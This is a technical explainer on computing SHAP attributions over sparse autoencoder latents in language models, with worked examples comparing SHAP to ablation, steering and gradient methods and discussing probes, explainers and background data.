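# SHAP attribution over sparse autoencoder features: how to compute it and what its rankings show

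## Sparse autoencoders, Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP attribution over sparse autoencoder features is a method for finding which concepts inside a language model produced a prediction. If a model classifies a film review as negative, for example, the prediction may come from a negated compliment, or from something that has little to do with opinion, such as the length of the text. The method combines two tools. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites the model's internal state as a short list of active units, many of which people can recognise as concepts. SHAP, a general machine learning technique, splits the prediction into shares, one for each unit.

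SHAP dates from 2017, and SAEs became popular for language models in 2023. But Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) claim in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* to be the first to apply SHAP systematically to SAE units. They used GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters.

### From the residual stream to latents

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a running sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back in. The stream does no processing of its own,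 but all communication between layers goes through it, so it is a natural place to look for concepts.

Examining the model's neurons one at a time works badly, though. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, mention a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of many neurons. A concept is then a direction in the vector space. If only a few of these directions are in use at any moment, one can search for a set of directions whose sparse sums rebuild every activation vector, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) proposes. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many interpretable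 features this way from a one-layer transformer.

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In the basic form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder turns a residual-stream vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ come from training, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder goes back the other way:

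$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of one latent. Many papers call latents "features", but in SHAP a feature is any model input, so "latent" is less ambiguous here.

Each latent has two vectors, which Liu and Deng (2026) insist on treating as a pair in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. The encoder vector (row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ in the equation above) determines which inputs activate the latent. The decoder vector $d_i$ (column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$) is what the latent adds to the reconstruction, scaled by its activation, so a latent with activation 3 adds $3d_i$. When people say that a latent "is" a direction, they usually mean $d_i$, which need not match the pattern that the encoder detects.

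Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second penalises activation so that most latents stay at zero on any one token. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but makes reconstructions worse. The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain above zero. Gao and colleagues avoid this with TopK, a variant that keeps the $k$ largest latents, sets the rest to zero and drops the second term. The GPT-2 Small SAE in Xie and Al-Moubayed's test is a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents and takes its input from layer 7.

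No SAE rebuilds its input exactly. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, keep the remainder in view by writing the activation in full. In the notation used so far:

$$x = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues used for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the error $\varepsilon(x)$ accounted for 1–15% of the variance in activations. This percentage is a poor guide to how much the error matters for the model's performance. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from a 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4's language-modelling loss rose to the level they would expect from a model with 10% of its pretraining compute. An attribution over latents gives no credit to the information in $\varepsilon(x)$ unless the analyst adds the error as a separate unit, as Marks and colleagues do in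 their circuits.

### The Shapley value

SHAP takes its rule for splitting a prediction from cooperative game theory. A game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$, which assigns a number to every group of players, or coalition. The number $v(S)$ is what the players in $S$ achieve without the others. The problem is to divide $v(N)$, what all the players achieve together, among them. Crediting each player with what they would achieve alone may not work when players help or hinder one another, because the credits may not add up to $v(N)$.

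Lloyd Shapley's solution, from 1953, lets the players enter a room one by one and credits each with the change in value at the moment of entry. Since the credit depends on who is already there, the rule averages over all $n!$ orders of entry:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what player $i$ adds to the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of orderings of the players in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

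Suppose there are two players. Ann alone earns 10, Bob alone earns 20, the two together earn 50, and with neither of them the earnings are 0. They can join in two orders, so each order has weight ½. Ann adds 10 if she comes first and 50 − 20 = 30 if she comes second, so her Shapley value is ½ · 10 + ½ · 30 = 20. Bob adds 20 if he comes first and 50 − 10 = 40 if he comes second, so his is 30. The two values add up to the 50 they earn together. Working together earns them 20 more than working separately, and each player's Shapley value is what they earn alone plus half of that surplus.

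Four axioms pick out this rule, and Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all of them:

- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so the division leaves nothing over.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive the same value.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Additivity: if one merges two games by adding their value functions, each player's value in the merged game is the sum of that player's values in the separate games.

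All four axioms concern how to divide a given $v$. They don't help someone applying the rule to a language model decide what the players are or what a coalition of them is worth.

### SHAP on a probe

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines both the players and the worth of a coalition for predictive models. In SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the players are the input features of a function $f$, and the game concerns one prediction $f(x)$. The worth of a coalition is the expected output when only the features in it are known, $v(S) = E[f(z) \mid z_S]$, where $z$ now stands for an input to $f$ and $z_S$ for the known features. The empty coalition is worth the average prediction, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. By efficiency, a feature's SHAP value is its share of the difference between $f(x)$ and this average.

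Computing Shapley values requires the model's output when some features are absent, but a trained classifier with a thousand inputs cannot run on six hundred of them. One earlier method, Shapley regression values, retrains the model for every subset of features, which is impractical for large models. SHAP instead fills in the absent features from a set of background data that the analyst picks. It leaves the features in $S$ at their actual values, copies the others from a background example, runs $f$, and averages the output over the background. This average matches the conditional expectation only if the features are independent, which Lundberg and Lee assume for convenience. They also prove a uniqueness theorem from properties close to Shapley's axioms, but it holds only once the analyst has decided how to handle absent features. Two analysts can therefore follow the rule exactly and get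 different numbers because they used different background data.

Using SHAP on an SAE requires a function that takes latents as its inputs. Xie and Al-Moubayed use a probe, which is a small classifier that they train on latent activations while the language model stays frozen. Their probe uses the activations at the last token to predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They train two versions, a logistic regression over all 32,768 latents and a small neural network over 116 of them. Gao and colleagues fit a separate probe to each latent, for each of 61 classification tasks, to see whether any single latent captures the task's concept.

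A made-up probe takes two latents as input, each off (0) or on (1). One fires on praise and the other on negation. The probe outputs 2 for praise without negation, −1 for praise with negation, and 0 without praise. The sentence to explain is "not a great film", which turns both latents on, so the output is −1. The background data are two sentences, one with praise only and one with neither.

| Latents set as in the sentence | Output with the rest from background 1 | Output with the rest from background 2 | Worth of the coalition |
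|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| praise | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| negation | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| both | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The praise latent adds 2 − 1 = 1 when it enters first and −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5 when it enters second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.25. The negation latent adds −1.5 or −3, so its value is −2.25. The two values sum to −2, the difference between the prediction of −1 and the average prediction of 1. The small positive value for praise averages an increase and a decrease, but the value alone doesn't show that the two effects had opposite signs. A linear probe has no such interactions, so each latent's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activation and its background mean. For a nonlinear probe, the 116 latents in Xie and Al-Moubayed's network form about 8 × 10³⁴ coalitions, so any practical method needs a shortcut.

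### Ablation, steering and what a label leaves out

A probe has no influence on the language model, so to find out what a latent does inside the model, one has to change the latent and see how the output changes. Ablation sets the latent to zero, or to a reference value such as its mean, and runs the rest of the model. Liu and Deng point out that setting latent $i$ to zero subtracts $z_i d_i$ from the residual stream, so any later change is due to that latent's contribution. Steering adds a chosen amount of $d_i$, whether or not the latent was already active. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, for example, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) raise the chosen latent by a multiple of the largest latent activation they recorded on the prompt.

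Most people who work with SAEs know latents by their labels, which are based on the inputs that activate a latent rather than on its effect on the output. Training doesn't produce these labels. The standard procedure, which the public database Neuronpedia follows, is to show a large language model the texts on which a latent is most active and ask what they have in common (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *SAGE*). The resulting label can be wrong even about the inputs. Neuronpedia labelled one latent in Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't", but Han and colleagues found that it responded to "can't" and stayed at zero on "won't" and "don't".

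Even a better description of the texts that activate a latent wouldn't establish its effect on the output, because those texts don't show how the model behaves when the latent is changed. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a unit that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it pushes the model towards the concept of war. The two concepts are related (trade war, bidding war), but nobody would predict the effect from the activating sentences. They also amplified units, let the model write, and asked a judge model to pick the resulting text out of three sets using only the unit's label. Labels based on top-activating texts generally did worse on this test than labels based on the tokens the unit promotes, but they did better at predicting what activates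 the unit.

Arad and colleagues measured this split by giving each latent an input score and an output score. Both use the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction most favours. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are on this list, and the output score measures how much strong steering with the latent raises the probability of a listed token. In samples of 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, latents rarely scored high on both. Latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and the reverse was true in the last third. One early latent fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Its label suggests that steering with it should make the model talk about primary things. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though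 the previous word had been "primary". The scores depend on the token list being a fair summary of the latent, which is less certain in early layers, but the steered text also shows a mismatch between what activates the latent and how it affects the output, without relying on the list.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, describe how people discover latents by observation and then use them for intervention. This mismatch can affect numerical rankings as well as labels. In their example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that an activation-based importance score ranked first for the task barely changed that probability, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The example shows that such reversals happen, but it gives little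 evidence of how often, because Guo and colleagues chose it after the fact to show a contrast.

The direct remedy would be to ablate every latent on every example, but each ablation requires a run of the model, and Marks and colleagues consider this impractical for large numbers of units. The main attraction of attribution is that it gives every latent a signed number for a particular prediction, in the units of the output, with far less computation. SHAP on a probe needs less computation than most attribution methods, because it doesn't run the language model again after one pass to record the activations. However, its shares add up to the probe's output, and GPT-2 Small doesn't use the probe. Only an intervention on the language model can show whether a latent with a large share also affects that model's own predictions.

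## Setting up and computing the attribution

Shapley values can divide either a probe's output (the probe game) or the language model's output (the model game) among the same latents. These are different games because GPT-2 Small doesn't use the probe. The formula is the same in both, but each value measures a latent's contribution only to the output being divided.

### The probe game and the model game

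From here on, $x_j$ is the activation of latent $j$, because the latents are now the inputs, and $h$ is the residual-stream vector that the SAE encodes. The probe game is the one from the praise and negation example. With $B$ for the set of background examples and $\bar S$ for the latents outside the coalition $S$, its value function is

$$v_{\text{probe}}(S) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f\big(x_S,\, b_{\bar S}\big)$$

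SHAP values for a probe can show which latents its prediction depends on and whether each one raises or lowers it, but the language model's later layers may not use those latents. This limitation matters less when the probe's prediction is the final output, as in a detector of AI-written text.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, define a value function for the model game. For each prompt they take the set $N$ of the 16 most active latents at one token. They then remove the contributions of the latents outside $S$ from the residual stream and run the remaining layers:

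$$v_{\text{model}}(S) = \psi\Big(h - \sum_{i \in N\setminus S} x_i d_i\Big)$$

$\psi$ is the rest of the model plus a rule that turns its output into one number, such as the score of one word minus the score of another. Everything else in $h$ stays fixed, including the SAE's error, so the full coalition reproduces the original vector. The Shapley values of this game would add up to the difference between the model's ordinary output and its output with all 16 contributions removed.

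*MinShap* (2026), a framework for finding redundant features, removes latents differently. It sets the latents outside $S$ to zero, decodes the remaining ones and passes the reconstruction to the rest of the model. The reconstruction omits the SAE's error even when $S$ contains every latent. The SHAP values therefore divide the model's output on the reconstruction among the latents, and this output may differ noticeably from the model's ordinary output.

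The model game can show how the language model's own output depends on the latents, at that layer and token and under that kind of removal. If the rest of the model were an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) of the edited vectors, the latents' effects would add up, as they do in a linear probe. Ma and colleagues tested whether the effects add up by fitting additive models to the outputs for sampled coalitions. In all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, the additive fit missed some of the variation, though often not much. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it typically missed about 2%. The model game takes a lot of compute because every coalition needs its own run through the remaining layers.

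### Choosing the latents and the output

The first step is choosing a language model, a layer and an SAE. The available published SAEs limit the options considerably. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, chose Gemma 2 because no other public family of SAEs covered several model sizes with the same training settings. Classifiers trained on latents from its middle layers did slightly better than those trained on latents from early or late layers. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, chose layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because ordinary probes on the model's activations did best there. They found that the number of latents in the SAE made little difference to probe performance, but that probes did better with SAEs that had more latents active per token.

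All of these are criteria for a good probe. They favour a layer where the concept is easy to read, but the latents there may have little effect on the output, as Arad and colleagues' steering tests showed for early layers. Anyone who plans to follow the attribution with interventions should therefore check that the latents at the chosen layer can change the output.

An SAE gives a separate vector of latents for every token, but the probe needs one vector per text. Xie and Al-Moubayed use the vector at the last token. This is reasonable in a model like GPT-2, where tokens cannot draw on later ones, so only the last position can include information from the whole sentence. The code needs some care because GPT-2's padding token is the same as its end-of-text token, and the last position in a padded batch may not belong to the sentence.

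The alternative is to pool activations across tokens. Gallifant and colleagues sum each latent's activations over the text. They also tried keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest latents per token before summing, and converting each sum to 1 if it exceeds 1 and to 0 otherwise. Keeping all the latents and converting their sums this way worked about as well as the best of the other methods and took less computation. Other classifiers use each latent's maximum activation over the text.

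The pooling method determines which quantity SHAP assigns credit to. With last-token pooling, it is a latent's activation at one position, which one can edit inside the model. With max pooling, it is the latent's strongest activation anywhere in the text. With sum pooling, it is the latent's total activation, which tends to grow with the length of the text, so a latent that fires weakly on every token can receive credit just because the text is long.

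The next choice is which latents to treat as players. Xie and Al-Moubayed's linear probe takes all 32,768 as input, but they train it with an L1 penalty, which sets most of the weights to zero. About 1,300 to 1,400 latents keep a non-zero weight, and the rest get SHAP values of zero. Their small neural network uses only the 116 latents that have a non-zero weight in the linear probe and are active on at least 5% of the validation sentences.

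This selection happens before SHAP runs, and SHAP does not account for it. If two latents carry much the same information and the filter keeps only one, that one gets all the credit. Which one it keeps can depend on chance, since Xie and Al-Moubayed found that refitting the linear probe without a fixed random seed changes which weights are zero, and therefore which latents are players. The 5% threshold also excludes latents that rarely fire but are decisive when they do. Kantamneni and colleagues instead take the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differs most between the two classes, which favours latents with large activations. Whatever the rule, the sentences used to select latents should be separate from the sentences to be explained. Xie and Al-Moubayed fit the probes on 47,144 film-review sentences, filter latents on another 10,102 and compute attributions only on sentences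 from a third set of 10,103.

The last choice is which model output to attribute to the latents. A binary classifier usually computes the log-odds, $m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and then converts them to the probability it reports with the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. $m$ is often called the margin in logistic regression and the logit in neural networks. Xie and Al-Moubayed explain $m$ for both probes. In a logistic regression, $m$ is a weighted sum of the latents, so each latent's contribution to $m$ doesn't depend on the others. This isn't true of contributions to $p$, because the sigmoid flattens out near 0 and 1.

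Suppose the log-odds start at 0 and a latent adds 3. On the probability scale, the latent raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.953 and gets a credit of 0.453. If a second latent also adds 3, $p$ rises only to 0.998, and each latent gets a credit of 0.249. The first latent's credit has almost halved, although its weight and activation are unchanged. On the log-odds scale, its credit is 3 in both cases.

Attribution methods must also explain the same number to be comparable. Otherwise, one can't tell whether two methods disagree or are explaining different numbers. A classifier with more than two classes has one score per class, and each latent gets a SHAP value for each score. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) explains the same point for tree models.

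### SHAP on a linear probe

The short formula for SHAP on a linear probe follows from the value function in one step. Let $f(x) = \beta + \sum_j w_j x_j$, and let $\mu_j$ be the mean activation of latent $j$ in the background data, whose choice is a question of its own. The worth of a coalition is

$$v(S) = \beta + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j \mu_j$$

When latent $j$ joins $S$, its term changes from $w_j\mu_j$ to $w_jx_j$ and nothing else changes. The gain is the same for every coalition, so averaging over orders of entry leaves it as it is:

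$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mu_j)$$

An example probe has three latents, with weights $w = (0.8, -1.2, 0.4)$ and intercept $\beta = -0.1$. The background means are $\mu = (0.1, 0.3, 0.5)$, and the sentence has activations $x = (2, 0, 1)$.

| Latent | Weight | Activation | Background mean | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | −1.2 × (−0.3) = 0.36 |
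| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |

The probe's output is 1.9 for this sentence and −0.18 on average over the background. The difference is 2.08, which is also the sum of the three values.

Latent 2 is inactive in this sentence but still gets an attribution of 0.36. Its weight is negative, so it usually lowers the output a little, and it gets credit for not doing so here. That makes sense if the question is why this sentence scores higher than average. But an inactive latent contributes nothing to the residual stream, so ablating it to zero would leave the language model's output unchanged. This is common because a sentence activates, on average, only 23 of the 116 latents in Xie and Al-Moubayed's filtered set, and the other 93 or so can only get credit for being inactive.

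### Why agreement with gradient methods proves little here

Two other common attribution methods use gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes. Integrated Gradients moves along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input and averages the gradient on the way. Gradient×Input, in the version that Xie and Al-Moubayed use, takes the gradient only at the actual input. Both multiply the gradient by the distance from the baseline. With $\mu$ as the baseline:

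$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j-\mu_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(\mu+\alpha(x-\mu)\big)\,d\alpha \qquad\quad \mathrm{GI}_j = (x_j-\mu_j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x)$$

In a linear probe, the gradient with respect to $x_j$ is $w_j$ everywhere, so both expressions reduce to the SHAP value, $w_j(x_j-\mu_j)$. Xie and Al-Moubayed confirmed this numerically. Their three sets of scores differed by at most about five parts in a million and had a rank correlation of exactly 1. They treat this as a check on their code. It can't be more than that, because all three methods compute the same formula on a logistic regression, so their agreement isn't independent evidence of which latents are important.

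The identity depends on the baseline. Many people compute Gradient×Input without subtracting a baseline. In the example, this gives 1.6, 0 and 0.4, which are the SHAP values for a background in which every latent is always off. Latent 2's attribution becomes 0, and latent 3's doubles.

The methods disagree only when the probe is nonlinear. A simple example is a single unit with two latents, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$ to the input $(2, 1)$, the output rises from 0 to 2.

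Exact Shapley values require the output for each coalition. Latent 1 alone gives ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, latent 2 alone gives ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, and both together give 2. Latent 1 adds 1 if it enters first and 2 if it enters second, so its value is the average, 1.5. Latent 2 adds 0 if it enters first and 1 if it enters second, so its value is 0.5.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the line $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. The unit stays at zero until $3\alpha - 1$ becomes positive, at $\alpha = 1/3$. After that the gradient is 1 for both latents, so the average over the line is 2/3. Latent 1 gets 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 and latent 2 gets 1 × 2/3 = 0.67. Gradient×Input uses only the gradient at the end of the line, which is 1, so it gives 2 and 1. These add up to 3, although the output rose by only 2.

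| Method | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| DeepExplainer | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Gradient×Input | 2 | 1 | 3 |

### DeepExplainer does not compute exact Shapley values

Xie and Al-Moubayed use DeepExplainer, the shap library's tool for neural networks, on their small network. It works backwards through the network and replaces each ReLU's gradient with the change in the ReLU's output between baseline and input, divided by the change in the value fed into it. In the example, the value fed in rises from −1 to 2 and the output rises from 0 to 2, so the ratio is 2/3. Latent 1 therefore gets 1.33 and latent 2 gets 0.67.

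These are the scores from Integrated Gradients, not the Shapley values of the game, although they add up to the right total. Xie and Al-Moubayed left on the library's check of that total, but it doesn't test whether the total is divided correctly. DeepExplainer's output is more accurately called an approximation to SHAP values.

The exact match with Integrated Gradients also holds beyond this example, for any network with one hidden layer whose output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, as long as both methods use the same baseline. Along the straight line from baseline to input, the value going into each hidden unit changes at a constant rate, so the unit's average gradient equals its total change in output divided by its total change in input. This is the ratio DeepExplainer uses.

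Xie and Al-Moubayed's network is of this kind, with one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units and a logit that is a weighted sum of them. DeepExplainer and Integrated Gradients still ranked the 116 latents quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Apart from a small error in the numerical integral, the difference must come from the baselines. DeepExplainer starts from each of the 100 background examples in turn and averages the results, while their version of Integrated Gradients starts once, from the mean of those examples. The correlation therefore measures how much the choice of baseline matters. It doesn't show how Integrated Gradients compares with Shapley values, because the experiment didn't include exact Shapley values.

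One could estimate the Shapley values by drawing a random order of the 116 latents and a random background example, switching the latents one by one from their background values to their actual values, and recording how much the logit changes at each step. Each latent's average change over many such draws converges on its Shapley value. A thousand orders take 117,000 runs of the network, or about 440 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second. Doing this for a sample of sentences would show whether DeepExplainer's errors are large enough to change a ranking.

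### What each explainer costs

The shap library offers a different explainer for each type of probe. The costs below are for one sentence and 100 background examples.

| Explainer | Type of probe | Result | Work for one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearExplainer | Linear | Exact | One subtraction and one multiplication per latent |
| DeepExplainer | Neural network | Approximate | One forward and one backward pass per background example |
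| TreeExplainer | Decision trees | Exact | Grows with the number and size of the trees |
| KernelExplainer | Any | Estimate from sampled coalitions | 100 probe runs per sampled coalition |

LinearExplainer takes so little compute that there is no need to restrict the set of latents to save time. DeepExplainer is also fast, at 100 pairs of passes per sentence through a tiny network, but it needs a network whose individual operations it supports. Xie and Al-Moubayed had trained theirs in scikit-learn, so they copied the weights into a PyTorch network with a linear layer, a ReLU and a second linear layer.

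TreeExplainer can compute exact SHAP values without going through all the coalitions because a decision tree tests only a few inputs on the way to any answer. It can handle absent latents by using background data or by weighting each branch by the number of training examples that went down it. These two options define different games and can give different values for the same trees.

KernelExplainer treats the probe as a black box. Shapley values are the solution of a weighted least-squares regression, as *A New Deep Learning and XAI-Based Algorithm for Features Selection in Genomics* (2023) describes for a network on gene data. KernelExplainer samples coalitions, computes the worth of each and fits the regression. With 2,000 sampled coalitions and 100 background examples, this takes 200,000 probe runs per sentence, which is feasible but wasteful for 116 latents. For all 32,768 latents, the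 regression needs at least as many coalitions as it has unknowns, or about 3.3 million runs per sentence. In the model game, where each run goes through part of a language model, even 200,000 runs per sentence is impractical for more than a few sentences.

A linear probe is therefore the natural starting point unless there is evidence that the latents interact. Xie and Al-Moubayed's neural network was slightly less accurate than their logistic regression (73.5% against 76.1% on the validation sentences), but it also had far fewer latents. They included the neural network because the three methods can't disagree on a linear probe. Both probes get about a quarter of the sentences wrong, and SHAP divides those predictions among the latents in the same way as the correct ones.

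### Classifiers built on latents

Researchers have built a fair number of classifiers on latents, mostly without SHAP. Higher accuracy is a weak reason to use latents. Gallifant and colleagues got better results from them than from a probe on the model's last-token activations, but Kantamneni and colleagues, who tried 113 datasets and a wider set of competing methods, found no consistent gain. When they used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of them, and average performance on new data was slightly lower than when they excluded SAE probes. A better reason to use latents is that people can read them, and what people learn from them depends on the explanation.

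The easiest option is to read the classifier's weights. *HalluSAE* (2026) fits a logistic regression to selected latents to detect a language model's false statements, and takes the non-zero coefficients as the latents' contributions. But a coefficient is the effect of one unit of activation, and a latent's contribution to a particular prediction also depends on how active it is. In the three-latent example above, latent 2 has the largest weight but contributes less than a quarter as much as latent 1.

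Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a more flexible classifier to separate AI-written from human text. They summed the activations of Gemma-2-2B's latents over each text and trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on the sums. For each layer that performed well, they took the 20 latents XGBoost ranked as most important, read the texts that activated them and steered the model with them. One latent, which Neuronpedia links to mathematical expressions, tracked needlessly complicated writing. XGBoost's importance scores cover the whole dataset and have no sign, so they can't show why the classifier flagged a particular text. TreeExplainer could have explained individual predictions from the same classifier.

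Some methods rank latents without attribution. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) trains a logistic regression on 512 latents and a synthetic copy of each, then ranks the latents with a statistic that uses the copies to control false discoveries. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) take a model that already classifies news articles and count, for each latent, how the model classifies the articles that activate it. A user can then look for latents that are often active when, for example, the model mistakes a science story for a business story. This is a good way to find possible causes of an error, but a latent can accompany an error without contributing to it.

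Additive classifiers allow a nonlinear response to each latent and still have simple SHAP values. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a detector for answers that don't match the documents the model was given. The detector is a generalized additive model, which learns a separate curve $g_j$ for each latent and adds up the results. Because it has no interactions between latents, the argument for the linear probe also applies here, and the SHAP value of latent $j$ is $g_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $g_j$ over the background. The detector did better than a neural network and XGBoost on the same kind of latents, so modelling interactions between latents didn't help, at least in this case.

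Among these applications, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses the method closest to SHAP. Its detector is a logistic regression on each latent's maximum activation over the text, taken at four layers of Gemma-2-2B. One version keeps only latents whose automatic labels accurately predict when they fire. To explain a prediction, the paper lists the latents whose removal would change the logit most. Setting $x_j$ to zero changes the logit by $w_jx_j$, so this score is the SHAP value for a background in which every latent is off.

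The explanations show what evidence a detector relies on. In a detector for AI-written peer reviews, one of the top latents fires on double colons after bold section headings. It is active in 11 human reviews and 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o. Another fires on the word "thorough". Anyone judging an accusation against a reviewer would want to know that the evidence is of this kind. To test the scores, Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite documents to remove what one latent's label describes, then compared the change in the logit with the latent's score. The rank correlation was between 0.69 and 0.81 for peer reviews and between 0.36 and 0.62 for a more varied set of texts. The correlation can be imperfect even though the score is exact for the classifier, because a rewrite also shifts other latents and the label may not fit the latent well.

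Papers in this literature discuss Shapley values only as part of earlier work or competing methods. Dugan and colleagues mention a previous application of SHAP to AI-text detectors, but it credited tokens rather than latents. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2026) compares an SAE built for classification with a competing method, ConceptShap, which assigns Shapley values to concepts it finds without an SAE.

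Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) had already applied a SHAP method to latents in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model, to recognise Alzheimer's disease, trained an SAE on its last layer and computed six kinds of attribution for the latents. One was Layer Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the input and a set of baselines and, like DeepExplainer, only approximates Shapley values. It explains the output of the fine-tuned model itself, so it is closer to the model game than to a separate probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed's claim to be first therefore holds only in a narrower sense. Mamalakis and colleagues merged the six attributions into one and judged the result by its sparseness and its stability under small changes to the input, whereas Xie and Al-Moubayed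 scored SHAP on its own against the effects of ablation and steering.

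## Choosing the background data

Every SHAP explanation compares one prediction with the average prediction over the background data. Someone who asks why a probe calls a review positive may want to know how that review differs from the average review, from negative reviews, or from the same review without the word "great". Each comparison needs its own background data and can rank different latents highest.

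### What to compare the prediction with

Suppose a latent has a weight of 0.8 in a linear probe and is active on 5% of the training texts, always at a value of 2. Its mean activation over the training set is 0.1. In a linear probe, a latent's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activation and its background mean, so the background data affects the SHAP value only through that mean.

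| Background | Latent's mean | SHAP value when active | SHAP value when inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every latent at zero | 0 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Mean of the training set | 0.10 | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| 100 training texts, 3 of which activate it | 0.06 | 1.55 | −0.05 |
| Negative reviews only, 1% of which activate it | 0.02 | 1.58 | −0.02 |
| One matched text that also activates it | 2 | 0 | −1.60 |

If the background sets every latent to zero, a latent's SHAP value is the amount it adds to the probe's log-odds. An inactive latent gets a value of 0, which makes sense because it adds nothing to the residual stream. But no text turns every latent off, so this background compares each input with one that doesn't exist.

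The zero baseline also gives a lot of credit to latents that are nearly always on. If another latent with the same weight is at 2 on 95% of texts and 0 on the rest, its mean is 1.9. On a text that activates it, its SHAP value is 1.6 with the zero baseline but only 0.08 with the training mean. The latent adds 1.6 to the log-odds of almost every text, so it explains little about why this one scores higher than others.

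The training mean suits that question better. Xie and Al-Moubayed use the mean of their background texts as the baseline for the gradient methods because most latent activations are zero, and with a zero baseline Gradient×Input would give every inactive latent a score of 0. This is a drawback only if a latent's absence should count as evidence, for example when a review scores below average because it contains no praise. Ablation involves the same choice, since it can set a latent to zero or to its mean.

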